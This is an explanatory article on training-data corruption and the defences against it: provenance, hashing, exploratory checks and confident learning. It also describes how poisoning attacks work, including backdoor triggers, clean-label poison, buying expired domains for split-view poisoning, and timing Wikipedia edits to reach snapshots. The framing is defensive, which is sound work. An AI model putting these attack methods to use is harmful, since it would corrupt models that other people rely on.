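# Data sanitisation and anomaly detection as defences against training-data corruption

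## How training data is corrupted and how defences are measured

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with a collection of examples, measures the mismatch with a score called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that score. The model learns its rules from the examples, so if they contain mistakes, it learns those too. Training-data corruption is any fault in the examples that makes a model learn something unwanted. It may be an accident, such as a photograph with the wrong label, or the work of an attacker, in which case it is usually called data poisoning.

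Data sanitisation means removing or repairing suspect examples before the final model trains on them. Anomaly detection is one way to find those examples. It scores each example by how unusual it is on a stated measure, and the highest scorers, called outliers, are then examined. Other defences come earlier, starting with control over who supplies the data, or later, ending with tests on the finished model. A common view is that keeping corruption out is much easier than finding it once a model has learned from it, and much of the evidence, though not all of it, supports this.

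### How a few examples move a boundary

A simple example is a classifier that sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", by a single measurement. Each class has 25 training examples. The left ones cluster around −1.5 and the right ones around +1.5, each with a standard deviation of about 0.77. Training averages each class and puts the decision boundary, the point where the answer changes, halfway between the averages, at 0. The classifier then gets about 2.6% of new objects wrong.

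Adding two examples at +12 with the label "left" changes the left average to (25 × −1.5 + 2 × 12) / 27 = −0.5 and moves the boundary to +0.5. The classifier now labels right-class objects between 0 and 0.5 as "left", so the error on the right class rises from 2.6% to 9.8%, although the bad examples make up less than 4% of the data. The effect is this large mainly because the bad examples are so far from the other data. Two mislabelled right-class objects at a typical position, +1.5, would have moved the boundary only to 0.11 and barely changed the overall error rate.

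The clusters are a one-dimensional version of toy data from an early study, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). The study also attacked a classifier trained on 100 images to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The attack gave one image the wrong label, then adjusted its pixels to do as much harm as possible. In the runs presented, that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of the wrong label alone. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the training data and the algorithm, and one image in a hundred is a large share. Still, a calculated error can do more harm than a careless one, and that difference matters for nearly every defence.

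### Accidents

Wrong labels are the best-documented form of accidental corruption. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, about twice the earlier estimate. The rate can be much higher outside image recognition. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) found that an average of 34.8% of the "bugs" in five datasets of software bug reports were not bug reports. All these figures come from data for testing models, which people have more reason to recheck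 than training data, so there is little reason to expect training labels to be cleaner.

A wrong label is also easy to confuse with a hard example. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were hard images showing a single, correctly labelled object that no model could name. Deleting every example that models get wrong would therefore remove many errors, but also some of the examples most useful for training.

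Harm from duplicates is harder to notice, since each copy may be a good document. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, filled 10% of a training run with repeated documents and varied how many different documents made up that 10%. Performance was worst at an intermediate number, which for a model with 344 million parameters meant repeating each document somewhat over a hundred times. That model performed no better than one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. What counts as a duplicate also depends on the model. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), two differently worded texts can push a capable model's parameters in the same direction, so the second adds little.

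Random noise in training data can do surprisingly little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) into the training text of a small model, GPT-2. With 20% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%, and average accuracy on four text-classification tasks did not fall. But 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary lowered accuracy on the same tasks by more than a point when a simple linear classifier was applied to the model's output, so the loss alone would have been a poor guide to the harm.

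Faulty sensors can also corrupt training data. A thermometer stuck at one reading fills a log with weeks of plausible but false numbers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attack that imitates such a fault. Systems that monitor industrial plants for intrusions often retrain on recent readings, and an attacker who mimics a corrupted sensor while those readings are being collected can teach the system to ignore a later attack.

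### Poisoning and its aims

Attackers' oldest aim is to make the model worse at everything, which security researchers call availability poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with planted examples that rotate the boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs until the classifier is useless. Wrong labels alone can do this, though the attacker may need a great many, and the damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy tests.

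Targeted poisoning aims to cause a particular error on a particular input, such as one person's photograph or one malicious file, without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. Average accuracy therefore barely changes, and NIST calls these attacks notoriously challenging to defend against.

A backdoor causes a model to make errors when its input contains a trigger. In the first demonstration in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained network then assigned that class to any image with the patch and classified other images normally. A defender who does not know the trigger has no obvious reason to test for it.

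Checking labels by hand would catch the crudest of these attacks, but not clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a human reviewer. For example, the attacker might alter a photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", so slightly that a reviewer still sees a dog. But the altered image's representation (the list of numbers the network computes for it) lies close to that of one chosen photograph of a cat, so training on the altered image leads the network to classify the cat as "dog" too. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels. This is the situation in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a sharing platform and antivirus tools then label it. Leaving the labels unchanged means that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

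Documented cases outside the laboratory are few and mostly unsophisticated. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016. It also lists attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and a case in which someone sent near-identical ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them.

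### Where a defender can act

Data passes through several stages on its way into a model, and each one gives the defender a different view and different powers.

| Stage | What the defender can see | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sources, contributors, dates, version histories | Which sources to accept, who may edit, which copy to freeze |
| Inspection | The dataset as a whole: counts, plots, samples | Labels, formats, duplicates, the collection plan itself |
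| Screening | A score for each example, sometimes from a first model trained on the suspect data | Which examples stay, and how much each one counts |
| Training | The loss and the parameter updates as they happen | The algorithm, the augmentation (training on altered or combined copies), the number of models that vote |
| Testing the finished model | Its outputs, and its parameters if the supplier provides them | Whether to release, repair or retrain it |

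Few defenders hold all five positions. Cinà and colleagues reduce the matter to whether the defender has the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control of the training procedure, and access to the parameters. A company that downloads a finished model may have only the parameters. One that hands its data to a contractor for training can screen the data but cannot be sure that the contractor used it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a model's parameters, which no inspection of the training set would reveal.

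Many defences assume a set of clean examples, but this set may also contain corrupted data, since people usually check it with the same tools and annotators as the rest of the data.

### Measuring a defence

The poison fraction, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. A screen's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples, of which 500 are poisoned (ε = 0.5%), and a screen has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The screen flags 450 poisoned examples and 1,990 clean ones.

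| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Even with these rates, fewer than one in five flagged examples is poisoned (450 of 2,440). If only 10 examples were poisoned, the same screen would catch 9 of them along with about 2,000 clean ones, or more than 200 clean examples for each poisoned one. Deleting everything flagged leaves 50 poisoned examples and cuts ε to about 0.05%. That may not be enough, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than the fraction for some attacks. About 250 documents have sufficed to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

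Researchers can measure the detection rate in laboratory studies because they planted the poison themselves, but nobody has a full list of natural errors. When Northcutt and colleagues screened ImageNet's validation set, their program flagged 5,440 images and human reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors, so a little over half the flags were right. The number of errors the program had missed was unknown until Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole set and found roughly twice as many errors as the reviewers had confirmed. The two projects defined an error slightly differently, but the program seems to have detected around half of the errors.

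Researchers measure the trained model's behaviour separately, using the attack success rate. For a backdoor, this is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. They also report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs the model classifies correctly, because a defence that ruins the model is not useful. Including test images that already belong to the attacker's class inflates the attack success rate. With ten equally common classes, even a perfect, unpoisoned classifier would score 10%. More seriously, a screen can detect 90% of the poison and still leave the attack success rate near 100% if the remaining tenth is enough to teach the model the trigger.

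### Adaptive attackers and random faults

All of these figures depend on which attack the researchers tested. A screen that deletes anything more than 3 units from the centre of its class removes both of the earlier poisoned examples at +12, so its detection rate against that attack is 100%. An attacker who knows the rule will put the poison at +1.4 instead, just inside the limit. The screen's detection rate then drops to zero, although it still helps somewhat because the attacker needs about 13 examples to move the boundary as far as the original two did.

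An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. In the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, where the attacker alters a trained model's inputs, NIST recounts how one team got around 13 published defences by designing attacks for them. It recommends that researchers try to break their own defences in the same way. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang got past screens for poisoned data in much the same way. Keeping the defence secret gives little protection, since defenders tend to use published methods and an attacker can practise against those.

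Peter Huber's 1964 model of bad data assumes that the data come from a mixture, (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the true source and Q is a source of junk. Each bad point arrives independently of the good ones. The "strong contamination" model drops that restriction. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) describes it, the adversary sees the data, knows the true model and the algorithm, and then alters a share of the points. A method that handles natural outliers may fail against such an adversary. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, any estimator that withstands adversarial outliers also withstands the natural extremes of heavy-tailed data. The reverse is false, even for estimating an average.

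More training data does not help the defender either if the attacker can corrupt a large enough share of it. Suppose a spam filter must get its error rate below 5%, and one kind of message makes up exactly 5% of honest mail. Of 10,000 training messages, 9,524 are honest, and 476 of those are of this kind, with correct labels. The attacker supplies the other 476, all of the same kind and all with the opposite label. The two labels now appear equally often on these messages, so the data cannot show which is right. Collecting ten times as many messages does not change this if the attacker also supplies ten times as many. The example illustrates a theorem of Kearns and Li. In the form that *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives, a learner with a target error of e cannot tolerate malicious noise at a rate of e/(1+e) or more, which is 4.76% for a target of 5%.

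If the same number of labels had been flipped at random across all 10,000 messages, about 24 of the flips would have landed on this kind of mail, leaving 476 correct labels. More data would have made the correct majority clearer.

Accidental errors can also be systematic. Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in common test sets mostly were. Annotators might mistake a tiger for a cheetah, but hardly ever for a CD player. A labelling guide that confuses two species of snake consistently shifts the model's decision boundary in one direction, much as an attacker would, and extra examples labelled from the same guide reinforce the mistake. Unlike accidental errors, an attacker can respond to the defence. In the spam example, where the votes are tied at 476 each, no screen that uses only the messages can break the tie, but a record of who sent them might.

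## Controlling where the data comes from

The provenance of data is the record of where it came from, who changed it and when. If that record showed that all 476 hostile labels in the spam example came from three accounts opened in the same week, the filter's owner could delete those labels and break the tie. Defences based on provenance do not depend on recognising poisoned data. This helps against an attacker who has studied the screens, but it also means that the defences miss harmful data from an approved source.

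### From source to training set

A team training a classifier to name animals in wildlife-camera photographs, for example, would first list its possible sources and decide which to accept. Its own cameras are the safest, and a museum archive is probably fine. A contractor who supplies labelled photographs needs a contract and some checking. The team should not use a website where anyone can upload pictures unless the project cannot do without it.

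The team then limits who can write to the collection. Labellers may propose a label but cannot replace a photograph, and a second person must agree to any change to the approved set. The team trains on a snapshot, a dated copy that nobody edits, because a live folder could change between the last check and the start of training.

The team computes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each file in the snapshot. It keeps the list of hashes where the people who edit the files cannot access it. Anyone who later copies the snapshot recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

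Corrections and additions go into a log that people can add to but not rewrite. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, recommends a cryptographically signed log of this kind. It also recommends a new entry whenever someone permanently crops, flips or resizes an image, so that the altered copy can be traced to the original.

The team holds new data in quarantine, in storage that the training program cannot read, until it has confirmed the source, compared the hashes and run statistical checks on the contents. The guidance is stricter and advises organisations not to store suspicious data at all. That protects the training set but discards evidence of who sent the data and what else they sent, so a sealed quarantine seems the better choice.

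### What a hash check proves

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. Suppose a text dataset includes a file that contains only the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with no full stop. The file's hash begins d7a8fbb3 and ends 37c9e592, and the maintainer publishes the full hash beside the file's web address. When a researcher later downloads the file, the download program computes the hash again. If the file is unchanged, the hash matches the published one. If someone has added a full stop, the hash begins ef537f25 and ends 8635fb6c, so the program discards the file.

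Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match practically proves that the file has not changed since the maintainer hashed it, but it is no evidence that the file was sound at the time. If the maintainer hashed a photograph of a tiger together with the label "cheetah", the pair will pass the check at every download.

The check also fails if an attacker can replace both a file and its published hash. A digital signature on the list of hashes guards against this. The maintainer signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key cannot sign a new list. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having each revision signed by the person who made it.

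### What it would have cost to poison public datasets

Most early poisoning research assumed that an attacker could get examples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on ten public image datasets and on Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found two weaknesses in how people distribute data.

Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would cost too much or republishing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domains that host the images later expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can put different images at the old addresses. Users who then download the dataset train on images that its maintainer never saw. This is called split-view poisoning.

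In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, by spending $60 on lapsed domains. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. The table gives some of the measurements, including those for a dataset released after the paper first appeared.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on lapsed domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | SHA-256 or similar hashes of the images |
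|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Yes, but most download scripts ignored them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Yes, but most download scripts ignored them |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the researchers' warning |
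| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | No |

New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

To test whether such small shares matter, the researchers simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker could not change the captions, so had to find images whose existing captions suited the purpose. Even so, $1,000 was enough to buy the domains that hosted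 those images.

The researchers bought several lapsed domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

The other weakness is that developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot for good. Articles were copied in order on a published schedule, so an outsider could predict when each one would be copied. The researchers estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that a well-timed attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest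 was 25.3%. These estimates leave out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to ban users, so a real attacker would probably manage much less.

### Defences and what maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed countering split-view poisoning by having maintainers publish a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that download programs could discard any image that did not match. To keep malicious edits out of Wikipedia snapshots, they suggested that the site either copy its articles in random order over 24 hours or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Random ordering would prevent attackers from timing their edits to the copying. Because reviewers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, a bad edit would be live for about a tenth of the day and would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. They estimated that holding the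 snapshot would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Six datasets now come with hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they saw, but it protects only those who turn it on. Three large datasets released after the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Wikipedia's parent organisation acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots, but the NSA guidance of May 2025 still described them as taken twice a month at known times.

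A good reason to leave the hash check off is that it can reject many harmless images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, since websites often resize or recompress pictures. Strict checking would therefore discard more than 60% of the images still available to exclude a few bad ones. A perceptual hash, which stays much the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so it gives little protection against a deliberate attack.

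A developer who keeps a private copy avoids most of this loss in later downloads, because the copy does not change when the websites do. The first download is still a risk, and any corrupted data it contained will pass the developer's hash checks.

### Official guidance and law

Government advice has largely adopted these proposals. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the joint guidance, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance, which is voluntary.

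The NSA document gives different advice for three kinds of web data. For lists of links such as LAION, it recommends hashes, a check at download, and regular checks by the maintainer for changed content. For collections such as Wikipedia, it recommends random or delayed snapshots. For raw web crawls, which have no trusted original to hash, it suggests accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. It advises organisations that cannot vet a crawl properly not to use one, at least until better ways of establishing trust exist. Few developers of large language models are likely to follow this advice, because they need so much text.

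Under the guidance, the team should verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If verification fails, the team should stop the run and audit the whole database.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) discuss similar measures more briefly in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy that is also voluntary. They recommend access controls, provenance records and proof of integrity against targeted poisoning, and hash checks for data from the web. They also point out an easily overlooked risk, which is that developers refine language models on examples and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could supply poisoned data.

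The European Union's AI Act contains binding rules, but the relevant ones do not apply yet. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must have data-governance practices that cover the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Article 15(5) requires these systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning. Neither article prescribes a technique, so a provider could presumably comply without hashing its data if it protected the data in some other way.

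These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the amendment, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

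### Tracing a fault and rolling back

When prevention fails, the same records help with the repair. Suppose the wildlife team's January snapshot holds 100,000 photographs. In March a contractor adds 5,000, and in April the team's own cameras add 20,000. In June, users notice that the classifier keeps labelling wild dogs as hyenas. The team checks its training photographs of both animals, sorts the mislabelled ones by source, and finds that nearly all of them came from the contractor's March delivery.

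If the team had only dated snapshots, it would have to go back to the January one and lose 25,000 photographs, most of them good. Because it recorded the source of each file, it can remove the contractor's 5,000 and keep the other 120,000. It then has to retrain the classifier, because deleting the files does not undo their effect on the existing one's parameters. If the new classifier still confuses the two animals, the March delivery was not the cause, or not the only one.

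The log should also show which snapshot the team used to train each model. Every model trained since March is suspect, and so is any model that another group built from one of them. Retraining might take an afternoon for a small classifier but can be extremely expensive for a large language model. A developer who saved copies of the model during training can restart from the last one made before the bad data went in.

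Sometimes investigators have only a single wrong answer to start from, with no obvious group of bad labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an attack on the finished model back to the training examples responsible. A provenance record can then link those examples to a supplier and to everything else that supplier sent.

The NSA guidance offers a rule of thumb for when to investigate a system in use: a gradual decline in accuracy probably means that the world has changed since training, while a sudden and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This would help against a clumsy attacker, but the effect of adding a few examples each month would look much like ordinary change, and a backdoor might not affect average accuracy at all.

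A "known good" snapshot is only one in which nobody has found a fault. If the contractor had also supplied some of January's photographs, reverting to the January snapshot would bring back part of the problem. Old snapshots may also be incomplete for legal reasons. Under the European Union's amended rules, for example, providers who use sensitive personal data to look for bias must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

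### Where provenance stops helping

Data from the open web is the hardest to control. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how automated programs build image datasets from it. LAION's program started with 20 to 30 billion image-text pairs, used a model to check whether the text matched the picture, and kept 5.85 billion. Another program, for Meta's image model DINOv2, searched 1.2 billion web images for those that resembled a trusted collection, and kept 142 million. Neither program checks who put a picture online or why, so clean-label poison would have a good chance of passing.

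Accepting only information that appears on many websites makes an attack harder, but only if the websites are independent. The trade publication ExecutiveGov, summarising work by other organisations, describes a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, the Pravda network, that tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. The network shows how one publisher can look like many. Popular chatbots have cited its pages, but they might have found them through live web searches, so the citations don't prove that the pages entered anyone's training data. The rule also discards true information that appears in only one place.

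Contractors pose a different problem because they have permission to supply data. A signed log can show that a contractor provided a label, but not that the label is correct. Rechecking a random sample catches careless work better than careful cheating. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a random check of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If a dishonest contractor changes only ten, all for the same rare species, the chance is about 10%. The NSA guidance suggests that buyers demand certification that data and models are free of "known compromised data", but a supplier who has never looked for problems could honestly sign that.

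Synthetic (model-generated) data can have a perfect provenance record and still be corrupted. Suppose a developer asks a trusted language model to write 50,000 practice questions with answers, hashes every file, and logs the model's name and version. If someone has poisoned that model, its answers may carry the fault into the new dataset, and some traits can pass between models through examples that look harmless. Every hash will still match, and the log will be accurate. To be useful here, the record would have to cover that model's training data, which outside customers usually cannot inspect.

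## Examining a dataset before training

A provenance record can show who supplied a label, but somebody has to look at the data to find out whether the label is right. Statisticians call an open-ended first look exploratory data analysis. The American statistician John Tukey promoted the practice and published a book called *Exploratory Data Analysis* in 1977. He thought that statisticians put too much effort into testing hypotheses they had chosen in advance and too little into using data to find new ones. His tools were mostly plots and simple summaries, such as the minimum, median and maximum of each column.

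These summaries also work as a security check. In the earlier left-and-right classifier, two examples at +12 shifted the average of the left class far but would hardly have moved its median. The maximum would have been +12, which stands out in a class centred on −1.5.

How finely the analyst divides the data also matters, because corruption can stay hidden until the data is split in the right way. In a well-known dataset of restaurant tips, a histogram with one-dollar bins has a single peak, but one with ten-cent bins shows peaks at whole and half dollars, because customers round their tips.

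### A sequence of checks

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, which are the range of values in each column and the number of empty fields. A negative age is clearly wrong, and a column that is empty for just one month suggests a broken export. For text, document length can be checked in the same way. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured the length of every document in ten large collections used to train AI models. In one of them, The Pile, nearly 1% of the documents were exactly 8,194 characters long. These were mathematics exercises cut off at that length.

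Next, the analyst counts the labels and compares the counts with the collection plan. Balanced classes can still contain problems. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Its 16 categories are almost equal in size, but 494 pages contain the phrase "image not available", and 375 of those have the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels classed every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 pages with other labels. There is no sign that anyone planted these pages, but the phrase had much the same effect as a backdoor trigger.

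Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical files have identical hashes, but near duplicates are harder. Two scans of the same page differ in thousands of pixels, and two copies of a form may differ only in what people wrote on them. Larson and Leach used the pages' representations in an image model to pick the ten training pages most similar to each test page, then compared the text and visual details of each pair. About 35% of the test pages had a duplicate or near duplicate in the training set, so test scores on this collection partly measure memory. The true share is probably higher, since the method missed about one matching pair in six when the researchers checked it by hand. Some duplicates are deliberate. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the makers of the Dolma 3 text collection repeated documents two to seven times to give good text more weight.

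If the provenance record is complete, the analyst can repeat these counts for each source and date. A sudden jump in submissions, or one contributor with an unusual mix of labels, is worth investigating.

Where several people have labelled the same items, low agreement can be a sign of careless labelling. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) paid crowd workers to label the stance of Reddit posts and expected an agreement score of about 0.80. The first two large batches scored 0.75 and 0.71. Several prolific workers had been labelling posts without reading them, even though the platform was set to admit only people with approval ratings of at least 98%. The study compared each worker's labels with the majority label of the seven others who had seen the same post, and removed anyone who agreed less than a quarter of the time.

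That method assumes that most annotators are honest. Annotators who conspire agree with each other, so they can look reliable. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives a way to split annotators into two groups by their patterns of agreement. The defender can tell which group is honest only if most annotators are honest or the defender already trusts one annotator.

Word or feature counts can reveal more when the analyst compares them with those of a reference dataset, or compares one class with the rest. Most RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code from the lawsuits. On the "handwritten" pages, 99.9% of the codes begin with the digit 5, against 20% across the whole collection. A classifier that used only the codes put 69% of pages in the right category, compared with 6% for guessing. A simple backdoor would also make a feature far more common in one class than in the others.

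The last check is to plot the examples on a map where similar ones appear close together. A program takes each example's representation from an existing model and reduces it to two dimensions. If the analyst colours the points by label, a cat mislabelled "dog" may appear as a single dog-coloured point among the cats. Colouring them by contributor may show a tight clump from one account. The reduction distorts distances, so a clump is weak evidence in itself, but it is a reason to open the files.

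### A breakdown that exposes flipped labels

Suppose a bank wants to train a fraud detector on 10,000 card payments that four outside firms have labelled "fraud" or "genuine". The bank expects about 20% of the payments to be fraudulent.

| Firm | Payments | Labelled fraud | Gift-card payments | Gift-card payments labelled fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 812 (20.3%) | 200 | 190 (95.0%) |
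| B | 3,000 | 591 (19.7%) | 150 | 142 (94.7%) |
| C | 2,600 | 517 (19.9%) | 130 | 124 (95.4%) |
| D | 400 | 80 (20.0%) | 20 | 1 (5.0%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 (20.0%) | 500 | 457 (91.4%) |

The total and each firm's share of fraud are exactly what the bank expected. The overall figure for gift cards, 91.4%, would seem fine to anyone who did not know what to expect. The problem appears only when the analyst splits the gift-card payments by firm. Firms A, B and C label about 95% of them as fraud, while firm D labels 5%. Firm D must also have labelled more of its other payments as fraud, or its total would be lower.

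There may be an innocent explanation, such as a client that buys gift cards for its staff. The analyst therefore opens the 20 payments and finds that all went to one shop that appears nowhere else in the data. A model trained on these labels could learn that payments to this shop are safe.

An analyst who tries enough breakdowns will find something odd by chance. With 50 firms and 100 types of payment there are 5,000 combinations, and if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking strange by luck, about five will. Tukey warned against using the same data both to find a pattern and to confirm it. The bank could check its suspicion by asking someone else to relabel firm D's payments.

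### Finding wrong labels with a model

A model trained on suspect labels can help find the wrong ones. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a four-step method for this that has become a standard tool.

1. Split the dataset into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction. These are out-of-sample probabilities: each comes from a model that never saw that example, so it cannot have memorised the wrong label.
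2. Set a threshold for each class. It is the average probability that the model gives the class, taken over all the examples with that label.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the likely label. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table of given labels against likely labels. Those with a given label different from the likely one are the suspects.

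With eight invented photographs, the predictions might be as follows.

| Photograph | Given label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | fox |
| 5 | fox | 0.1 | 0.9 | fox |
| 6 | fox | 0.2 | 0.8 | fox |
| 7 | fox | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| 8 | fox | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog |

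The threshold for dog is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65, and the threshold for fox is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.55. Photographs 4 and 8 are suspects. The model gives photograph 7 a higher probability of being a dog than a fox, but it is not a suspect because 0.6 is below the threshold for dog. Separate thresholds help when a model is generally more confident about one class than another.

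| | Likely dog | Likely fox |
|---|---|---|
| Given label dog | 3 | 1 |
| Given label fox | 1 | 2 |

The second row adds up to 3, but four photographs are labelled "fox", so the method multiplies that row by 4/3. This gives an estimate of 1 + 1.33, or about 2.3 wrong labels in eight.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that under certain conditions the method finds every error exactly. The main condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so every dog is equally likely to be labelled "fox". They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after switching 20% of the labels in a way that met this condition. It found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. Removing the flagged images before training raised the model's accuracy from about 79% to 91%.

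The table of counts can also expose faults in the list of classes. In ImageNet's training set, the largest entry was 645 images labelled "projectile" that were probably missiles, and the method also found a class that appeared twice under the same name. Relabelling images would not fix problems like these unless the list of classes also changed.

### Error rates in well-known test sets

Northcutt and colleagues later used confident learning for their survey of ten test sets. They had five crowd workers look at each flagged example or, for the two largest sets, at each example in a random sample of those flagged.

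| Test set | Contents | Share of checked flags confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
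| ImageNet | Photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
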